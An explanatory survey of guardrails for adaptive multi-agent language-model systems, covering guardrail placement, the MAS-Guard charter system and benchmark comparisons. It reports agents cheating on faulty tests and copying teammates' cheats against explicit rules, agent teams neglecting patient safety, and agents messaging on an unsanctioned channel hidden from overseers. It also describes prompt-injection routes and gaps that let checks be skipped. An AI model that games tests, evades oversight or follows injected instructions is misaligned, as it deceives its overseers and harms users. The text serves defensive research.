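# Safety guardrails for multi-agent language-model systems whose roles and structure change, and how well they withstand faults and attacks

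## What are guardrails, and when is a multi-agent system adaptive?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can allow, correct, pause or block the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions. Developers first built guardrails for chatbots, in which one model answers one user. Language models now also run as agents, which operate in a loop, keep state between steps, and can call tools or message other agents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on a task by exchanging messages or sharing memory. It is adaptive if its members, or their roles, permissions or message routes, can change while the system is in use.

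Guardrails are separate from the caution a model acquires in training. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call trained behaviour "embedded" rails, because it is part of the model and users cannot easily change it at run time. Their NVIDIA toolkit adds "programmable" rails around the model, which a developer can write and edit without retraining the model. Rebedea and colleagues advise using both, especially where safety is at stake.

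### From one agent to a graph of agents

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop of the company's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

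The model only produces text, and the surrounding program carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. A check between the model's request and the program's action can therefore prevent the action.

To describe a group, researchers usually draw a directed graph, in which each agent is a node and each arrow is a channel for messages. The shape of this graph is the system's topology. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, give a compact version. An arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* means that *i* receives *j*'s output as context. The output of agent *i* is then

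oᵢ = f(pᵢ, x, Cᵢ)

where f is the model that the agent runs on, pᵢ is its role prompt (the text that tells it what job to do), x is the task, and Cᵢ is the combined output of every agent with an arrow into *i*. The formula also shows why errors travel. Whatever is wrong with oⱼ becomes part of Cᵢ, and through oᵢ it can reach agents that have no direct contact with *j*.

The following example, adapted from *MAS-Guard* (2026), by Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, has three agents. A user wants a summary of department statistics emailed to a colleague. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns subtasks and routes messages, asks a database agent for the statistics, which runs a query and sends back the figures. The orchestrator writes the summary and passes it to a notification agent, which emails it. In a diagram of which agents can message each other, arrows run both ways between the orchestrator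 and each of the other two agents, but no arrow connects the database agent and the notification agent.

Now suppose one database record contains a sentence telling the reader to send private records to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that an agent may follow as if its user had given it. The database agent cannot send email, but its output goes to the orchestrator, which passes its own output to an agent that can send email.

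### Where a guardrail can sit

A developer could try to catch the problem at any of five points.

| Position | What passes there in the example | What a check can look for |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request and the recipient's address | Text meant to make the system drop its instructions |
| Retrieved data | Rows from the database | Hidden instructions, private fields |
| Tool call | The database query, the command to send the email | A query on private records, an address the user never gave |
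| Message between agents | The figures on their way to the orchestrator, the summary on its way to the notification agent | An unexpected sender or route, personal data |
| Final output | The orchestrator's confirmation to the user | Leaked data, a false report that the email went out |

Existing tools cover these positions unevenly. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, in the current NeMo Guardrails documentation, lists rails for input, retrieval, dialogue, tool execution and output, and notes that input and output rails are the most common. It lists no separate rail for messages between agents, a position that a chatbot does not have. Coverage can be partial even at a single position. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

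### Kinds of guardrail

Content classifiers are the most familiar kind of guardrail. They score text as safe or unsafe, and a classifier that also blocks what it scores as unsafe is called a safety filter. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source guardrail system for agents that Meta also runs in production. Its classifier, PromptGuard 2, checks for wording typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. If it flags a web page, the system drops the page before the agent reads it.

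A programmable rule specifies in advance what should happen in a given situation. In NeMo Guardrails, developers write such rules in a small language called Colang. A language model first restates each user message as a short standard phrase. If the phrase matches a conversation path a developer wrote, that path determines the next step, such as a polite refusal to discuss politics. If nothing matches, the model chooses the next step. The rules are exact, but the model can wrongly determine whether one applies.

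Some failures are hard to recognise in any single message. A travel-planning agent may have good reason to read a user's chat history and to contact a website, but sending that history to the website is a leak. Trajectory auditors examine the whole sequence of steps. LlamaFirewall's auditor, AlignmentCheck, follows the agent's reasoning and compares it with the user's goal, and the system halts the agent if the two diverge. AlignmentCheck's developers still called it experimental in 2025. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) points out that an auditor that is itself a language model can fall for the same injected instructions as the agent it monitors.

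Permission checks determine only whether a given agent may perform a given operation, regardless of how the text reads. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on its Claude models) describes a list of forbidden tools that applies regardless of other settings. Developers can also attach a hook, a piece of code that runs before a tool call and can reject it. The hook runs in the application, outside the text that the model reads, so an injected instruction does not become part of the rule. After a rejection, the model receives a notice and typically tries another approach. Permission checks are the most predictable of these guardrails but also the narrowest. They can keep the notification agent out of the database, but they cannot detect wrong figures in a permitted email.

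### Faults, attacks and how to score a guardrail

A fault is any defect or disturbance in the system, such as a lost message, a crashed tool or a wrong answer, whether or not anyone intended it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something its owner or user does not want. The difference matters because a guardrail designed to detect malice can miss an accidental fault that does the same damage.

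Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* illustrates this with two cases. In the first, an attacker has planted a hidden instruction on a travel site, which PromptGuard or AlignmentCheck can catch. In the second, a coding agent copies a popular web example that contains a security hole. PromptGuard can't detect this because nobody has injected anything, but a third component, CodeShield, examines the code and rejects it until the agent produces a safe version. Both cases are single-agent illustrations, not measurements.

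Experiments on attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends on the whole system, since an attack can get past a guardrail and still fail because the agent ignores it. It has to be considered together with utility, the share of harmless runs in which the system completes its task, because a guardrail that blocked everything would bring both numbers to zero.

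A false alarm occurs when a guardrail flags or blocks something harmless. False alarms lower utility, but they don't always make a task fail, since an agent can often find another way to finish. Rebedea and colleagues tested their input and output checks on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. Without the checks, a system running GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of the harmful requests. With both checks, it blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. The test involved a single model with a fixed structure.

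The effect of a 2% false-alarm rate depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a filter with these rates would stop nearly all 10, along with about 200 harmless ones. The effect also depends on the number of checks, and a long agent task passes many. With 30 checks per task, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of harmless runs would hit at least one.

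### What can change while a system runs

Most business applications still fix their topology at design time, according to Wibowo and Polyzos. In a predefined workflow, an agent that an attacker controls can use only the tools assigned to its own step. When an orchestrator chooses the route at run time, that limit depends on the orchestrator's decisions. Four parts of a system can change at run time: its membership, roles, topology, and permissions or memory.

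**Membership** changes when agents join or leave. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct other agents, defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy in which the orchestrator creates subagents during the task and gives each one a role, a model, tools and context. The Chinese company Moonshot AI sells such a system. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that its limits rose from 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps with the model Kimi K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps with K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* page also gives a limit of 300 subagents for the version that runs on Kimi K3. At that scale, no developer can write a separate rule for each member in advance.

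**Topology** can change while the members and their roles stay the same. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, redraw the message graph in every round of work. A manager agent sets a goal for the round. Each worker then writes its messages plus two short descriptions, one of what it needs and one of what it can offer. A separate encoder model turns the descriptions into vectors of length one, qᵢ for agent *i*'s need and kⱼ for agent *j*'s offer, and the system computes their similarity:

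rᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

*i* receives *j*'s private message for the next round only if rᵢⱼ exceeds a set threshold. A software developer agent might ask for interface specifications in one round and test cases in the next, so its connections change accordingly. On code and mathematics problems, DyTopo beat the strongest alternative by an average of 6.2 points across four language models. A side effect that matters for safety is that an agent's own wording helps determine who receives its messages, even when the agent is faulty or under attack.

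**Roles** change when an agent gets a new job description. *MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes roles and topology together. An "Architect" agent writes candidate roles for the task. The system discards candidates that break the required format or contain forbidden words, then adds the most useful of the rest to a short fixed chain (for programming tasks, a dispatcher, a programmer and an evaluator). After each round, it can rewrite the prompt of a role whose messages have not helped. It can also switch off or swap one connection, as long as a path to the final judge remains and no loop appears.

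People build such systems because they can improve accuracy. Using DeepSeek-V3, MetaGen averaged 95.1% accuracy across five benchmarks. A group in which every agent could message every other averaged 89.1%, slightly below the 89.9% of a single model prompted with worked examples. The benchmarks used harmless tasks and did not test resistance to attack. In MetaGen, a role's definition includes its tools, so an agent that writes a new role also proposes a new set of permissions.

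**Permissions and memory** can change even when the graph does not. In Codex, a single agent, a user can alter the sandbox or approval settings mid-conversation, and an outside tool server can change the list of tools it offers while the agent is working. MetaGen stores roles that proved successful and reuses them in later tasks, so a bad role that passed its test could carry over into those tasks. Anthropic warns that when its software summarises a long conversation to save space, specific instructions from the beginning may disappear. A safety instruction that appears only in the opening prompt could be lost this way, and Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the software reloads with every request.

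In *Roles with Rails*, Ge and Guo (2026) compared eight families of systems and found that only two, MetaGen and their own SERO, fully adapt both the set of roles and the topology. SERO adds and removes roles in a pool that lasts from task to task. Other designs draw a new graph for each question and then freeze it. These are borderline cases because the structure around a guardrail is stable within one run but different in the next.

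The email example becomes adaptive if the orchestrator adds an agent partway through the task. Suppose the database agent has already returned its figures when the orchestrator finds that the recipient reads only Portuguese. The orchestrator creates a translation agent, writes a role for it, and has it send the translated summary directly to the notification agent. The system now has a fourth agent, a role that no developer has reviewed, and a new route to the agent that sends email. The translation agent needs only to read the summary, but it has whatever permissions the orchestrator gave it.

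The translator can now introduce an ordinary fault. If it leaves "1,250 employees" unchanged, a Portuguese reader may take the comma for a decimal point. An attack also has a new path, because an instruction hidden in the database could reach the notification agent in a language that nobody tested the original classifier on. If the developer had written a rule that only the orchestrator may message the notification agent, that rule would now block a harmless summary. Deleting the rule would let the summary through, but it would also let any agent that joins later message the notification agent.

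## Why do guardrails made for one model miss failures in a changing group?

A simple chatbot takes in a message and returns a reply, so a developer can check everything that passes by checking those two. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and argues that this stops working once models act as agents. Harm can then come from a combination of individually permissible actions, and a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that runs through another.

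A developer who builds a guardrail for a single model can usually assume that the check receives the whole context, one boundary separates trusted from untrusted parties, the model keeps the same role, the developer knows every channel, and normal behaviour resembles the examples used to train or tune the check. In the email system described earlier, a single change during the task can break any of these assumptions.

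### Five assumptions and what breaks them

With one agent, a check can read the user's request, the retrieved data and the draft reply together. When the orchestrator adds a translation agent, a filter on that agent's output receives only the Portuguese text. Without the database rows or the original request, the filter cannot check whether the figures are right or whether the user wanted a given detail sent. A lost message would leave it with even less context.

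Guardrails made for a single chatbot assume one trust boundary, between the user and the model. In a group, one agent may be entitled to data that another is not. If database rows include salaries, for example, the orchestrator may need the salaries to calculate an average, while the translation agent has no reason to receive them.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured how often this kind of boundary fails, running 485 corporate, financial, medical and legal scenarios under several topologies with the model Qwen3-32B. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so a monitor that only counted leaks would have registered almost no difference between topologies. But the recipients changed. Disclosure to added agents was zero by construction with only the two original agents. In runs without an adversary,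 it reached 35.3% with one coordinator and six workers, and 49.9% in a two-level hierarchy of seven agents.

Each topology stayed fixed during a run, so these figures compare systems with different structures and do not capture the effect of a structure changing mid-run. Leakage also depended on more than the graph, varying about 150-fold between software frameworks. Ogundoyin and Ikram then tested a filter that checks whether a given recipient may have a given value. It cut the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of authorised ones. Blanket redaction, which removes sensitive values regardless of recipient, preserved only 20.5%. Most of the remaining leaks were values that the detector had missed, which no rule about recipients can fix.

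Guardrails made for one model depend on that model keeping the same role. Suppose the recipient replies with a question, and the orchestrator gives the notification agent access to the database so that it can answer. The developer wrote that agent's check to look for wrong addresses, because an agent that only sends email has no records to leak. The check still works as written, but it does not look for private fields.

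A guardrail that checks only known channels can miss data that moves another way. For example, the database agent might save its full results in a shared folder that the translation agent later gets permission to read. The translation agent can then get the rows without receiving a message, so a message filter never runs. For this reason, Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with its own access controls and checks on what agents retrieve.

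Designers may not know that a channel exists. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on a message board that their designers had not sanctioned. The intended topology had no links between those agents, so guardrails placed only on its links would have missed the messages.

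**Familiar behaviour.** Agents routinely give each other commands. An orchestrator may properly tell the translation agent to disregard the English draft and use a corrected one, and an injection classifier tuned on chat could flag that as an attack. Agents can also behave differently in a group, as the experiments on cooperative teams described below show.

### A leak in which every message passes

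Suppose the orchestrator splits the database work among three new agents, each with one table. The first can match customer numbers to names, the second to purchases and the third to insurance claims. The orchestrator puts one question to each and receives three answers:

1. Customer 417 is called John.
2. Customer 417 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit.
3. Customer 417 has no insurance claim for a heart condition.

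A filter that blocks health details about a named person passes all three messages, because the first contains no health detail and the other two contain no name. But the orchestrator can combine them to infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is probably monitoring himself for one. None of the messages contains that conclusion, so no filter on messages could have caught it.

The case adapts an example from Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. There is also a formal version of the problem. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that work in sequence, each with a privacy limit of the form

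I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the private information held by agent *i*, Oᵢ is its output, εᵢ is the limit, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the paper's analysis, every agent can meet its own limit while the sequence as a whole leaks far more.

A toy example makes this plausible. The first agent holds a private yes-or-no answer and flips a coin. On heads it reports the answer, and on tails it reports the opposite, so its report alone reveals nothing. The second agent knows how the coin landed and has no reason to treat that as private. If it passes on both the report and the coin flip, the reader can recover the answer, even though both agents have met a limit of zero on leaking their own private information.

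Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios in which one agent tried to assemble either a private fact or a harmless one from several other agents' answers. In the simplest set-up, each answering agent reasoned step by step about its own data alone. The questioner failed to obtain the private fact in 31.1% of cases when the answering agents ran on Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. When the answering agents pooled their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply, the questioner failed in 86.5% to 89.9% of cases. It obtained the harmless fact in 66% to 70% of cases, slightly more often than before.

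GPT-5 did better still, at 92.1%, when each agent had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past queries, so stronger models may not need to pool everything. All these tests used a fixed set of agents. The questioner also received a correct plan in advance, so the leakage is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

Much less is known about how often such leaks arise in ordinary work. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents for cases where the two agents' views together revealed a protected value that neither had alone. An automated judge flagged 503 pairs, but a manual audit rejected all of them. Patil's scenarios were designed to contain pieces of information that fitted together. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios, the common failure was an agent forwarding a private value directly to another agent that should not have had it.

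### Which guardrails run in a chain of agents

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building systems of agents, an agent's position determines whether its input and output guardrails run. According to *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's current documentation, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output.

Suppose a developer builds the email system with handoffs, in which one agent passes control of the conversation to the next. The orchestrator hands over to the translation agent, which hands over to the notification agent. The developer has attached an input guardrail and an output guardrail to each agent.

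| Agent | Its input guardrail | Its output guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (first) | Runs | Does not run |
| Translation agent (middle) | Does not run | Does not run |
| Notification agent (last) | Does not run | Runs |

Neither of the translation agent's guardrails runs. Adding an agent can also disable a check elsewhere. If the orchestrator adds an agent at the end of the chain to write the user's confirmation, that agent produces the final output, so the notification agent's output guardrail no longer runs.

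Guardrails can also act too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the SDK's TypeScript guide, stated in March 2026 that input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, which reduces delay. The agent may therefore have already used tools by the time a guardrail stops it. A developer can set the guardrail to finish before the model starts, but this slows the response. In the email system, running the guardrail first could prevent a forbidden database query that might otherwise run before the check stopped the task.

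Reorganising the agents affects tool guardrails less, because developers attach them to a tool and they run at every call. A check on the email tool would apply even if a newly added agent called it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A request for human approval also pauses the run when the tool call comes after a handoff. However, according to the TypeScript guide, tool guardrails do not run on hosted tools or on the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

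### Cooperative teams that neglect safety

A group can fail even when nobody attacks it and all its agents share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models from Anthropic. In their main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings.

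The team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times and scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the two weaker models.

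More capable models did not always have a wider gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, observed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. After a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so they account for

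(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% is a statistical association and may overstate what the behaviours caused. The recommender task gave weaker support, with a share of 16% that was not statistically significant.

Reviewing each programmer's work before accepting it did not reliably fix the problem, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the score by an average of 31.8 points over the ordinary team, enough to match or exceed a single agent. The lead alone added 26.4 points and the specification alone 15.2.

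The remedy also worked on ten consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, where an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of the team's proposals above the single agent's. It only partly closed the recommender gap with Opus 4.6. All the software teams kept the same members and roles. In an adaptive system, the safety lead's job would also have to pass to another agent whenever the lead left or changed role.

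### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the sepsis teams, problems went unaddressed because agents kept to their own parts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents do look at each other's work. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. They covered six commercial models, though about four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

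Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that found a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced that rate to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68, so being in a team was not enough to raise the rate.

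A reviewer can reject almost every cheating submission and still not stop cheating from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is close to perfect by the usual measure of a guardrail. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated too. Blocking a submission did not keep other agents from reading it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected work would help.

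To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, connected each agent to six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The connections did not change during a run, so the experiment does not show whether changing them would speed up the spread or contain it. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

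Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking may depend on the set-up, since another team, cited by Vaid, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

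Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if the record labelled it accepted. Correcting the record later only partly reversed the effect. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

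## Can rules be attached to roles, routes and messages?

A filter that reads one message at a time cannot tell whether the sender was entitled to send it or the receiver to have it. One remedy is to give the filter that information along with every message. MAS-Guard, the Oracle system from October 2026 that supplied the email example, takes this approach. Kachuee and colleagues describe everything that happens in a system as a series of events, each with five parts:

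event = (type, sender, receiver, payload, context)

An event's type might be a user's input, a tool call, a tool's result, a handoff or a message between agents. The payload is the content, and the context is whatever else the surrounding program can observe at that point. When the orchestrator passes on the finished summary, the type is "message between agents", the sender is the orchestrator, the receiver is the notification agent and the payload is the summary. The guardrail takes this event, the events before it and the developer's rules, and returns a decision.

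### Local experts, charters and the control plane

MAS-Guard has two layers. The local layer, A-Guard, works inside each agent and consists of three "experts", which are prompts to a separate model, Gemma-4-26B. One checks the user's input for attempts to override instructions, and another checks tool results for them. The third checks whether tool calls that could change something fit what the user wanted. It considers only the kind of action, so if the user asked for an email, it would accept an email to the wrong address. All three experts let ambiguous cases through.

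The system layer starts from agent charters, which are written contracts that each cover one role. A charter states the role's objective, the message formats an agent in that role may receive and send, the kinds of content it must not handle (such as passwords), and capabilities such as internet access. It can also list permitted or forbidden topics in plain language. Agents with the same role can share a charter.

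The control plane applies the charters to a particular system. It holds a register that links each running agent to its charter, and lists of routes that are always allowed or always blocked. A fallback covers routes on neither list. Messages on allowed routes must still pass the other checks, and both the sender's and the receiver's contracts apply.

Checks on routes, formats and capabilities are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code runs them and gives the same answer every time. Checks on topics are semantic, because a model has to interpret the message. Either kind of check can lead to one of four decisions.

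| Decision | Effect | Example in the email system |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The event goes ahead | The database agent returns department averages |
| Reflect | The agent gets feedback so that it can correct itself | The summary drifts into forecasts that nobody asked for |
| Confirm | The event waits for the user's approval | The notification agent is about to send a second email that the user did not clearly request |
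| Block | The message never arrives, or the action never runs | The database agent tries to contact the email service directly |

If MAS-Guard's checks disagree, the most restrictive decision applies, in the order block, confirm, reflect, allow. An extra check can stop more attacks, but it can never overturn another check's false alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar rule for systems that combine code with a model's judgement, in which a rejection by the code stands even if the model approves. However, MAS-Guard lets an event through if its checks overrun their deadline, which was 45 seconds in the experiments.

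### The email example, check by check

Suppose again that a database record contains a hidden instruction to send private records to an outside address. A-Guard's tool-result expert reads the rows before the database agent does and should block them. If it misses the instruction, the database agent may try to contact the email service directly. The developer has not allowed that route, so the control plane blocks the attempt.

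A different violation can pass every deterministic check. Suppose the database agent returns too much data, and the orchestrator's summary mentions that one department head is on long-term sick leave. The orchestrator is allowed to message the notification agent in plain text, and the notification agent is allowed to send email. The sentence about sick leave contains no identity number or other pattern that a scanner could match. However, the notification agent's charter can forbid data that the requested email does not need, and a model applying that rule can flag the sick leave because it is not a department statistic.

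Either a model or code could check for an unapproved recipient. MAS-Guard's sample charter describes the restriction in words, for a model to interpret. If the program stored the approved address in a separate field, code could check that the recipient's address matches it exactly. How the developer stores the information therefore partly determines how much of a policy the code can enforce.

One recorded test run shows the same split between the checks. An attacker posing as a director of e-learning turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's individual records. A-Guard on its own permitted the request, which also passed the format and capability checks. The semantic check blocked it because the request fell outside the agent's role.

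### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues ran 6,615 attacked tasks and 1,850 harmless ones from six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve groups of agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) test attacks on cooperating agents, AgentLeak tests for leaks of private data, and OmniLeak uses a database-and-email workflow. The other two, OverThink and Agent Security Bench, test a single agent.

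Besides measuring attack success, the researchers set a utility criterion. A guardrail meets it if the protected system's score on harmless tasks is at least the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unprotected system's score. MAS-Guard met it overall with all three agent models.

| Agent model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, unprotected | Utility, MAS-Guard |
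|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The criterion is lenient where a benchmark has few harmless tasks. ACIArena has only 99, and the unprotected GPT-5.6-Terra systems scored 80.8% on them, ±8.8 points. A guardrail could score almost nine points lower and still pass. MAS-Guard scored 81.8%, so it would have passed without this margin.

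The researchers also tested eight other defences. These are the results with GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Defence | Approach | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-Guard | Local experts, charters and control plane | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | Keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's view | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text as data | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | Judges tool calls before they run | 10.6% | 40.5% |
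| AgentDoG | Audits the sequence of steps | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | Later version of AgentDoG | 19.1% | 37.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | Combines injection, alignment and code checks | 22.1% | 48.5% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after untrusted text | 26.3% | 50.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | Removes text irrelevant to the user's request | 27.8% | 47.2% |

Of the eight, only LlamaFirewall and Sandwich met the overall utility criterion, and both left most of the successful attacks in place.

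This ranking calls for caution because Kachuee and colleagues adapted all the rival defences to their own test set-up, and a defence can perform very differently when another team implements it. An and colleagues, who devised ACI-Sentinel, found that it cut the success rate of one type of attack on a team of coding agents from 79.4% to zero. In the MAS-Guard experiments, it lowered attack success on ACIArena only from 24.0% to 22.5%. The two teams used different models and separate implementations, and either could explain the gap.

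MAS-Guard also used information that most of the systems it was compared with lacked. A coding assistant wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample tasks separate from the test tasks. The ACIArena charters forbid answer tampering, needless refusals and calls to outside addresses, which are all attacks in that benchmark. For AgentLeak, a program filled in a new charter for every case, listing exactly which fields the agents could and could not share. The results therefore apply to owners who can accurately describe the permitted behaviour in advance.

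### Which checks did the work

The researchers then tested MAS-Guard with parts switched off. With GPT-5.6-Terra, overall attack success was 26.4% with deterministic checks alone, 7.8% with the local experts alone, and 5.1% with the local experts and semantic checks.

The overall figures give every attacked run equal weight, and 54% of those runs come from the two single-agent benchmarks. Recalculating from each benchmark's score and number of runs separates the two groups:

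| Checks switched on | All six benchmarks | Four multi-agent | Two single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Deterministic | 26.4% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| Semantic | 21.7% | 5.5% | 35.3% |
| Local | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

The local experts account for almost all of the improvement with a single agent. In groups of agents, the semantic charter checks account for most of the improvement, and adding everything else gains only another half a point. The multi-agent figures are low throughout partly because OmniLeak, which supplies a third of those runs, caused almost no leaks even without protection.

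By the same calculation, FIDES has an attack success rate of 1.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra on the four multi-agent benchmarks, compared with 5.0% for MAS-Guard, and it met the utility criterion on all four. FIDES lost utility mainly on OverThink's questions, where its score fell from 81.3% to 49.1%. MAS-Guard's lead in the overall ranking is therefore not a reason to prefer it to FIDES for a group of agents.

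Semantic checks can block legitimate requests, as MAS-Guard did in one harmless AgentLeak case where the request contained only authorised fields. Attackers can also adapt to checks that rely on a model's judgement, such as those in MAS-Guard and ACI-Sentinel. When An and colleagues tuned attacks against ACI-Sentinel, the success rate against a two-agent system rose from 6.7% to 36.7%. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks tuned to MAS-Guard.

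### Why route and format rules added so little

Most of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and tools that the agents were supposed to have, so the deterministic checks found no violations in them. In several tests, the researchers had also configured the checks to enforce little. The control plane had no charter rules for OverThink, the capability checks were off for Agent Security Bench, and unlisted routes could pass for ACIArena.

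Even the small improvement from 27.1% to 26.4% may be mostly chance. More than half of it comes from OverThink, where Kachuee and colleagues describe the control plane without A-Guard as inert. The checks did catch some attacks. In one ACIArena run, an attacker steered an agent towards reporting to an outside site, and a deterministic check blocked the agent's message because it contained a web address.

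Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify. Code cannot enforce a vague requirement, such as an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe", unless someone defines "unsafe".

Rules are easier to enforce when they are explicit. Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks for specialised agents and found that code could enforce 74% of the stated requirements, nearly always with a simple check. One such rule forbids an airline agent from cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers suggest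 that a clear rejection prompts the agent to try a safe alternative. These benchmarks test individual agents, but a company's refund limits or database permissions would be just as easy to state for a group.

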